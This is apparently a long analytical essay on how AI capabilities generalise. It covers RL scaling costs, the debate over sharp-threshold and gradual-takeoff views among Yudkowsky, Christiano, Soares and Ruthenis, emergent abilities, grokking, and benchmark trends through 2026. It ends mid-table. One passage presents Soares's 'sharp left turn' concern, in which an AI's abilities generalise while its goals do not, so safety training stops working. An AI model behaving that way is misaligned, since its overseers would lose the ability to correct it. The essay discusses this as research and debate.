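Early increases in reinforcement learning (RL) were good value because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times more on it raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading companies were close to that point and that most further gains from RL would have to come from longer reasoning. Users pay for longer reasoning every time they run the model, whereas a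 company pays for training once.

Barnett and colleagues want to scale RL up to about the same point, where it costs as much as pretraining. The two analyses therefore differ more about what this spending would achieve than about how much is needed. Ord's charts show results on a maths competition, so they can't show how many other abilities also improve. A small gain per tenfold increase in RL would be a poor return if it affected only maths, but a good one if it came in a hundred fields.

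### Ord's assumptions after a year

Results from 2026 support the shape of Ord's curve. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports gains that follow a straight line on the same kind of chart over thousands of RL steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern on training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not trained on. In both cases, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of training.

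A straight line can't continue past 100%, and it may level off much earlier. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on RL, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The paper tested its predictions only on the kind of problems used in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested other fields. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The curves predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. A developer can therefore predict the effect of more maths training on maths better than its effect on programming or planning.

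The slope is the weakest part of Ord's analysis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the charts have few data points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. It also cites an experiment in which a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would cut the increase in Ord's example from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Developers had little reason to make RL efficient while they spent little on it, so improvements of this size are plausible.

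Epoch AI also disputes that long reasoning stays expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though the newest abilities can still be expensive.

The slowdown Ord expected had not appeared by December 2026. Scores on FrontierMath more than doubled in the first nine months of the year, and time horizons kept growing at least as fast as before. Not all the gains depend on longer reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, hardly needed extended reasoning to win the ARC-AGI-3 games. These results don't show that RL became efficient, because companies may have improved pretraining or spent far more.

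### What the companies don't publish

Only the companies could separate these causes, and they don't publish the mix of tasks they train on. In a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel told Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that RL had no publicly known scaling law, and asked whether RL was supposed to teach models particular skills or how to learn. Amodei answered that his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Information about the scale of the effort is easier to find than information about its results. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

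The public experiments are tiny compared with the training of leading models. *Where and What to Reward?* used between 20 and 27 GPU-hours for each training run, and most of the controlled studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Such experiments could underestimate transfer in leading models. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested models on invented word problems, the models transferred a skill learned through RL to a new setting only if their pretraining had included enough of that setting, and leading models are pretrained on far more of almost everything. But the experiments could also overestimate transfer, because a base model can make easy gains, such as learning to finish its answers, that a leading model has already made.

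Microsoft AI, which has revealed more about its training than most companies, trained three separate specialist models and then combined them into one. One specialised in science and maths, one in programming and using tools, and one in helpfulness and safety. This fits the contingent explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, since a company that expected one kind of training to improve everything would have less need for three. But separate runs are also easier to manage and keep one kind of training from interfering with another. To measure transfer at this scale, a company could train a second copy of a leading model without any tasks from one field, such as law, and publish how far it fell behind the original in that field.

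## Why do some expect a sharp threshold and others gradual gains?

In experiments so far, transfer has been partial. Some researchers expect it to broaden a little with each generation of models. Others expect a generality threshold, a point past which a system can learn almost any cognitive task. If there is such a threshold, progress through the invented list of 10,000 kinds of work is a poor guide to how much time is left before general intelligence. Developers might have covered only 2,000 kinds when a system crosses the threshold and learns the other 8,000 by itself.

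### The case for a threshold

In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in a long written chat whether AI would cross a sharp threshold or improve gradually. Yudkowsky based his case for a threshold on human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear plants, though their ancestors had never been selected for metallurgy or nuclear physics. He inferred that very different fields share a core of reasoning, and that a system with this core can work in fields it never trained for. He thought the language models of 2021 had only memorised enormous numbers of shallow patterns.

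Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, calls crossing this threshold a "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects one team's AI eventually to generalise so far beyond its training distribution that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without being trained for its greatest feats. This would not require the AI to rewrite its own code. Soares thinks an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different training tasks, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to every sum. A system that has learned enough of these lessons should quickly pick up the rest. He worries most that the AI's goals won't generalise along with its abilities, so safety training that seemed to work would stop working.

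Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) states the sharp-threshold view most explicitly. It holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between", and that language models don't. A model told that vulpnftj = −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj correctly answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis thinks the model has a stored procedure for sums with a blank for the variable's name, and that more abstract procedures with more blanks let it handle almost any request. On this account, training builds these procedures, but the model can't build new ones for itself, which is the ability Ruthenis considers general intelligence.

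Ruthenis adds that an AI's crossing of the threshold might not be visible at first. Humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built civilisations. Similarly, a newly formed core of general intelligence might control little of an AI's behaviour, so the system would look like any other language model. Beating an unfamiliar game wouldn't prove that the core exists, because the game might be close to games the model already knows. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether it has such a core.

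### The case for gradual gains

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view in a 2008 debate. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, but other parts of his case have held up better. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In a 2021 follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Carl Shulman said Hanson expected AI software to be so diverse that many specialised companies would have to supply it.

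Yudkowsky replies that GPT-3's breadth refuted Hanson's belief in specialised software. It does count against the idea that every field needs its own program, but it doesn't refute gradual progress, because a single program can cover many fields and still improve in small steps.

Christiano's own argument, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be very valuable, so many companies would try to build it, and one would probably succeed before anyone built the more capable system. AI should therefore transform the economy before any system can do everything. Christiano specifically predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year,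 compared with 3–4% at the time of the debate.

Yudkowsky objects that a weaker version of a technology may exist and yet achieve almost nothing. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite was close to sustaining one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo contained few new ideas, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano replies that Go programming was a small field until a large laboratory entered it. He thinks such jumps become rare once companies are spending billions, because they will already have found the easy improvements.

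That answer works best if everyone knows where to look for the decisive idea. If the idea lies outside the methods that attract the most money, heavy spending on language models won't prevent a jump. Soares says a central disagreement is whether AI still lacks large insights or already has nearly all of them. Christiano thinks AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' aeroplane was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and that the rest is steady engineering. Sutskever is closer to Yudkowsky on this point because he thinks models need a better way of learning, but that view doesn't require him to expect a threshold.

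Rohin Shah, another participant in the follow-up discussion, asked why human-level intelligence should be a special point, since nothing special happened when bridges first exceeded ten metres. Most technologies improve continuously, so he started from a probability of about 5% that AI would be an exception. Rob Bensinger replied that the history of other inventions is weak evidence about AI. Someone in 1800 trying to predict the power of a nuclear bomb would have needed physics, not the history of the steam engine. Shah accepted that a new physical principle would change his estimate but saw no equivalent in AI. His low starting figure is reasonable, but unlike bridges, general intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans.

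### Does Turing completeness imply a threshold for intelligence?

Computer science has an all-or-nothing property of this kind, called Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A laptop qualifies if one ignores the limit on its memory, but a basic pocket calculator doesn't, because no sequence of button presses will make it play chess.

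Ruthenis argues that human minds have the same universality. With pen and paper, people can model anything that mathematics can describe. They do this by grouping details into larger ideas, such as treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. Any capable agent needs this skill because the world is too big to model in full detail, and the agent can't know in advance which new ideas will help. Ruthenis reasons that if this skill is all-or-nothing, general intelligence is too.

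But Turing completeness concerns what a machine can eventually compute, not how quickly. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every possible rule, written as a string of binary digits, at a billion rules a second. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 digits, which take 13 days to try. Strings of 100 digits would take about 40 trillion years. A person might find the same rule in a minute by starting with plausible ones. The program is universal, since it would eventually find any rule, but it is too slow to be useful. It lacks the efficiency that Chollet's definition of intelligence measures, which comes in degrees.

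In the comments under the post, Ruthenis says Turing completeness is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which also needs a planner that can use any new concept as soon as it forms. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing because Turing completeness is. This doesn't follow, because an ability with an all-or-nothing prerequisite can still vary by degree, just as cars all need a working engine but differ in speed.

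The commenter cfoster0 objected that computers became Turing-complete decades ago and that researchers have since combined them with planning methods in many ways. The theoretical agent AIXI plans with every possible program as a model of its world, but practical approximations of it have not brought a matching leap in results. Ruthenis maintained that planning with newly formed concepts requires a special algorithm. People can hear the rules of a new game and work out how to play it without trial and error, while animals learn only from what happens to them.

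Ruthenis also compares general intelligence to probability theory, whose rules follow uniquely from a few simple requirements. Perhaps there is also only one right way to be generally intelligent. But people break the rules of probability to different extents and reason better or worse accordingly, so a single correct method need not produce a threshold.

### A threshold that AI may already have passed

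Even if the comparison with computers is sound, it suggests a very low threshold. Rule 110 is Turing-complete, though it is only a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There is no further threshold of this kind above Turing-completeness. In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 suggests that AI may be similar and that neural networks of about 1995 might already have had what they needed. All progress since would then have come from more computing power and better knowledge.

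Another commenter agrees that there is a threshold but compares a system just past it to a programming language that can express anything but is very hard to use. Such a system would still have to build up its own stock of useful concepts, which would give people some warning. Humans seem to be in this position, since a person needs years of education to become an aeronautical engineer.

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that developers could already build AIs that would learn anything given enough time, but that these would be too slow to be worth building. Because such universality is so useful, he expected developers to accept higher costs to get it early, so the first universal systems would be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but not reassuring, because developers could then give such a system 100 times more computing power, and it might start with skills that early humans lacked,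 such as writing code. Weak first systems would therefore not guarantee much warning unless later progress was also slow.

When cfoster0 asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis answered that people would understand much less of it. Octopuses, for example, might succeed through plans that no human could understand. cfoster0 thought that much of nature did baffle people at first, and that they gradually worked it out. The history of science fits that account, but it also fits Ruthenis's, because people may have had the capacity to understand lightning long before anyone did. Another commenter found the property hard to define, because humans seem to lack it under a strict definition, while most animals and language models have it under a loose one.

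### What separates humans from chimpanzees?

The human case is better evidence for a threshold because it happened. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. No chimpanzee can drive a car, even with ten times the human accident rate. A fairly small genetic change evidently brought abilities in many fields at once.

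Christiano answers that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction in chimpanzees, not usefulness, and that an ability nobody is selecting for can change abruptly when selection happens to favour it. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that humans became able to do nuclear engineering even though natural selection didn't select for that either. This shows that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, but not that AI will develop in the same way. Yudkowsky himself says that current training methods lead somewhat more towards broad, shallow ability that arrives piece by piece.

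People also disagree about how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain. Jaan Tallinn, summarising both sides for Christiano and colleagues, wrote that one camp thinks evolution found the core of general reasoning. The other thinks human brains became just good enough for culture to accumulate, and that this accumulated culture is what made spaceships possible. The timing supports a large role for culture, because human brains have changed little in the past 10,000 years, while people went from the first farms to the Moon. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra, so culture can't be the whole explanation.

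A simple model shows how the two could work together. Suppose each generation discovers n useful things and passes on a share r of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge then settles at:

stock = n ÷ (1 − r)

| Share passed on | Stock of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2n |
| 90% | 10n |
| 99% | 100n |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the stock by ten, even though tests would show individuals to be only slightly better at learning from their elders. A modest change in the brain could therefore have had enormous effects without adding a new core of reasoning. A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposed that general intelligence itself follows the same arithmetic, partly because giving GPT-4 a score of zero seemed strange.

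This explanation has mixed implications for AI. Language models learn from humanity's written culture, so they already have much of the benefit that humans took millennia to build up, but they are still poor at adding to it from their own experience. If developers solved continual learning, thousands of copies could share their discoveries with almost no loss, and AI might then make a jump like the human one. Unlike early humans, though, it would be competing with a civilisation that already accumulates knowledge quickly. Christiano argued in 2021 that even GPT-3 could in principle improve itself, only far more slowly than people were improving AI. He thinks the important moment comes when AI outpaces human researchers.

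### Can a smooth cause have an abrupt effect?

Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a sharp threshold, and his best example of one is a nuclear chain reaction. In the reaction, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none if k is 0.999 but grow to about 22 million if k is 1.001, so a 0.2% difference in k determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible.

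The example shows that abrupt effects are possible, but their speed depends on how long each generation takes. At k = 1.001, the total doubles every 693 generations. That takes under a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 231 years if each generation is a new AI model every four months. Crossing 1 has an abrupt effect only if generations are short or k keeps rising.

Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so progress would at first double in roughly a year rather than in seconds. Later doublings would be shorter. If the first took 12 months and each one after that took half as long as the one before, an infinite series of doublings would fit into 24 months. Gradual progress can therefore be very fast, which is why *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls the usual term for it, "slow takeoff", misleading.

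Practical uses can also have sharp thresholds when the technology improves gradually. Aeroplanes improved steadily for years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919. That first flight was days faster than the fastest liner. Similarly, a small gain in reliability may be enough for a company to let an AI agent work on its accounts unsupervised.

One reader of Ruthenis's post combined the two views, arguing that universality is all-or-nothing but depends on traits that grow fairly smoothly, such as how complex and general a model's learned rules are. On this view, a model becomes universal when those traits reach a certain level, and nothing has to jump at that moment. Becoming universal might start a new feedback loop, but the reader saw no reason why it should be much stronger than the existing one, in which AI helps researchers build better AI.

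Ruthenis thought it would be stronger, because a system that can build one new idea on another doesn't have to wait for experiments. Existing data may already contain the answers to many open questions, as they did for protein shapes. This is plausible in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking, but less plausible in AI research, where GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't match a human training method even when it could run experiments.

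### What would count as evidence?

Both views imply predictions that could prove wrong, but their supporters have rarely stated them with dates and numbers. The table gives testable versions of these predictions.

| Measure | Sharp threshold | Gradual gains |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark histories | Results on truly unfamiliar tasks stay poor for years, then rise in many unrelated fields at once, without a matching rise in spending or training | Results on unfamiliar tasks improve over several generations of models, roughly in line with computing power and research effort |
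| Spread between models | The first system to cross pulls far ahead in almost every field, and rivals can't catch up by spending more on older methods | Leaders stay months to a few years ahead, and different companies lead in different fields |
| Warning time | Anything from hours to months between modest and overwhelming ability | Years in which AI visibly speeds up research and economic growth |

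If AI has already passed a low threshold, we should expect much the same progress as if gains were gradual. A jump on a single benchmark would be weak evidence for a threshold, since developers may have trained for that benchmark. To support the threshold view, we would need to see a jump across fields that nobody had prepared for.

People who expect a sharp threshold make few predictions about what will happen before it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks. Soares says he could change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels. He also admits that current sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is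 already available.

Ruthenis made the riskier claim that no AI could be superhuman in mathematics alone, because inventing new mathematics takes the same machinery as everything else. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, while leading models were still failing to design useful evaluations of AI. Perhaps mathematics of that quality doesn't need general intelligence, or general intelligence has arrived without the sweeping jump. Ruthenis could reply that the proof only recombined known ideas, that Alpöge supplied the crucial ones, or that Claude has a weak core that doesn't yet show elsewhere. None of these replies is absurd, but the result still fits the gradual view better.

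Christiano's predictions have had mixed results. In 2021 he guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would make it at most about $320 million by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion, and programming tools surely account for more than $320 million of that. The growth was much faster than he expected, but it took years, and customers could see it happening.

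Christiano's prediction about world output has not been settled. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its trend until a sudden end, because regulation and slow adoption will hold weaker AI back. Todd found that AI had no large effect on GDP by October 2026. Yudkowsky would expect this, but it also fits gradual gains in AI that businesses have been slow to adopt. Christiano would be wrong if a system that could do nearly all human work appeared while growth was still 3–4%.

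Direct tests of learning avoid the problem of slow adoption. Ruthenis considered training a model only on knowledge from before a certain date and asking it to make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the model may only need to combine known ideas, and if they came much later, most people would fail too. A commenter on the same post predicted in 2023 that a good test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, would show a modest amount in the language models of the time. The commenter expected later models to improve fairly continuously rather than leap from nothing to human level.

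## Have gains in generalisation been sudden or smooth?

Researchers have disagreed about sudden gains in language models since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, defined as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

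These jumps were hard to foresee. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and three times as many parameters.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent, the chance of success is p^L. For a task with 20 steps:

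| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The model improves steadily, but the last column alone makes the ability seem to appear from almost nothing. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model can raise the probability it gives to the correct option from 10% to 30% without earning a mark, then earn a full mark at 35% because that option is now the most probable.

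Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions, because a test of 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

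Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact matching could hide gradual gains. They also found that, among small models, the probability given to right answers rose with model size even while scores stayed flat. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks gradual on a finer measure. For many users it should, since a bank can't use a total with one wrong digit. Forecasters need the finer measure because it starts to improve before the ability appears.

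### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Later work has shown that scoring explains many of the jumps, but some remain under continuous measures, and some coincide with abrupt changes inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They form during a brief window of training, when the model's ability to learn from its prompt also improves sharply.

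*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and maths problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. On the exams, the probability that models gave to the correct option also began to rise only at that point. The shared starting point looks like a threshold, but scores rose gradually after it.

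Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs grew fairly smoothly with model size.

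Suppose the share of successful runs is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another developer repeating the experiment could see the jump at a different size. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which every run failed, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

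*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified a cause for some of these jumps. The researchers followed models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs at each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then jumped. The timing varied between runs, but the jump came earlier on average in larger models. It happened when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

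A model can learn individual skills abruptly and still improve smoothly overall. If 1,000 skills each appear at a different moment, average performance across them rises almost in a straight line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments that showed the reverse, in which many components improved gradually but together produced a sharp jump. These experiments used small models and simple skills, so they don't show that leading models acquire complex skills in the same way.

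### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed form of generalisation that researchers first described in 2022. A small network trains on half of the possible sums in something like clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon memorises all of these sums but does badly on the other half. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen sums suddenly climbs to nearly 100%.

The change inside the network is more gradual. The mechanism that computes the sums develops while the test score is still flat, and the score rises once that mechanism outweighs the memorised answers. A network can therefore be progressing towards generalisation even when its test score is not improving.

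Grokking is weak evidence about large language models, because the networks in these experiments see the same few examples thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says nobody has shown that the numerical findings apply to large-scale pretraining.

### A model that lost and regained an ability

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found that the language models it examined moved back and forth between memorising and generalising, whereas grokking suggests that a network starts generalising after memorising and stays there.

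They wrote test items on which copying a pattern gives a different answer from working out the problem. In one, the examples are 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and the model has to solve 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern of answers instead of subtracting gets 4, not 8. Another test labels happy film reviews "negative" and sad ones "positive" to find out whether the model follows these examples or its habit. A third uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, but most people's first thought is 10.

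Wen and colleagues ran the tests on saved versions of four open models: OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. On the subtraction test, the larger OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It lost the ability and regained it within 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of its training up to that point.

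A fall from 81% to 0% could in principle be a scoring effect. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 52% on every item and the tempting one 48%, a shift of a few points would turn a perfect score into zero. Wen and colleagues therefore also tracked the difference between the two probabilities, and it swung as well. They checked several other explanations:

- On ten ordinary datasets, the same models' accuracy changed smoothly, so the swings were not general noise.
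- One extra training step barely changed the answers, even when the step was large.
- Averaging the parameters of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

Wen and colleagues propose that circuits compete for capacity and that the current training text influences which one prevails. To test this, they continued training one saved version of the model on text from periods when the model had generalised, and it kept generalising. Text from periods when the model had copied patterns had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the data matter, though it comes from a preliminary experiment on a single test.

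The swings don't fit a one-way threshold, since a model that had crossed one should not fall back. They also rarely coincided across tests. A version that followed the reversed labels for film reviews was hardly more likely than others to follow reversed labels for news topics (the correlation was below 0.1). If one core of general reasoning were switching on and off, the tests should have moved together. The correlations were higher in larger models, so generalisation could become more unified with scale.

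### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Capacity may also explain why some abilities appear only in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a model gives its space to whatever reduces its error most. In their simplified theory, each feature of a task has a utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature helps with it

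A model with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that each task's features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. A feature's utility is how much it helps multiplied by its task's share of the examples. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features learns only the common task's features, however long it trains. A model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

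Small models also lose the little they learn from a rare example, because updates for common tasks overwrite it before the next rare example appears. A larger model has already mastered the common tasks, so those updates are weak and what it learns from rare examples accumulates.

Huang and colleagues tested this on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by adding two invented tasks to ordinary training text. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in every batch of text to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer, and they also solved examples they had not seen. Grouping the same number of examples into widely separated bursts made learning worse, as the overwriting explanation predicts. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues say that other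 causes, such as learning more from each example, probably contribute.

On this account, models pass many small thresholds as they grow, one for each task, rather than gaining every ability at a single size. Huang and colleagues add that showing a model a task more often may work better than making the model larger. A developer can therefore obtain a particular ability by training for it, as assumed in the contingent explanation of rising scores.

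### The acceleration since September 2024

Jumps on single tasks should largely average out in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without test-time reasoning. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. The rise has been steady since early 2025. After o1 took the lead in December 2024, each new leader through June 2026 beat the previous one by at most about 3 points.

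The break itself was fairly sudden. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. In the September data, the jump is almost 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

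The jump came with new methods, including more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it isn't evidence that models crossed a threshold simply by growing. It may not extend to all tasks. Epoch AI found the acceleration in its index, in METR's time horizons and in a set of maths tests, which all lean towards work that a program can check. It found none on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit code for unusual machine-learning problems and have no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Part of the index's acceleration may come from a change in the mix of benchmarks.

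### How a steady rise can saturate a benchmark in months

The index predicts scores with an S-shaped curve, so each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. (A success rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.) Going from 1% to 90% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. How long this takes depends on the benchmark's steepness and on how fast the index rises:

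| Each index point multiplies the odds by | Points needed to go from 1% to 90% | Time at 6 points a year | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 37 | 6.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.4 | 20 | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.25 | 8.4 | 1.4 years | 7 months |

On FrontierMath, the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1% to GPT-5's 25% implies a multiplier of about 1.2. A benchmark with a multiplier of 2.25 would go from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in seven months, even if the underlying trend stayed the same.

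A rise can also look sudden because the index itself moved quickly. Chollet called o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But the index rose by 18 points between GPT-4o and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 5% to 53% between the same two models, which implies a multiplier of only about 1.2, so ARC-AGI-1 was no steeper than FrontierMath.

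### Threshold or steep curve on ARC-AGI-3?

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 could reflect a threshold or a steep curve. The table compares these scores with the index for models that probably all ran in the standard harness. Astra's index comes from a slightly later calculation than the others.

| Model (2026) | Index, with 90% interval | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 0.50% |
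| Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 2.11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 166 | 62.7% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the odds grew by a factor of about 390 over 7.3 points, or roughly 2.25 per point, so smooth progress could produce a rise of about this speed on a steep benchmark. The scoring rules help explain the steepness, since a player that cuts its moves from four times the human baseline to twice raises its level score from 6% to 25%. Small improvements in planning can have large effects on the score, as they do in a task with 20 steps.

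The curve doesn't fit every model. It predicts about 3% for GPT-5.6 and 4% for Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 scored 30%. Opus 5 would fit if its true index were about 164.3, just inside the interval. It may also have been unusually good at keeping useful notes, which the standard harness rewards, or have had more practice on similar games.

Some features of the rise do look like a threshold. Scores stayed flat from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 while the index gained almost 4 points, and then rose quickly. But scores this low are a poor measure of underlying ability, because a model can get half a percent by finishing a few easy levels. ARC Prize's results from July to November also fall mostly at the extremes, with eight of the 19 scores below 6% and six above 96%. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would a steep curve, since few models would score in between.

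Other features count against a generality threshold. Five models scored between 7% and 73%, so partial success was possible. Rivals also caught up quickly, with Google passing 97% six weeks after OpenAI's 99.95% and Anthropic doing so about four weeks after that. Most importantly, Astra's general score made no matching leap. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicted a leading index of 165.3 for early September, and Astra scored about 166. A model that had crossed a threshold beyond which it could learn almost anything should have scored well above the trend.

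A narrower threshold remains possible. Models may have needed one particular skill, such as turning observations into a plan, and acquired it abruptly. Better data could separate this from a steep curve:

| What to measure | Result if models crossed a threshold | Result if the benchmark is steep |
|---|---|---|
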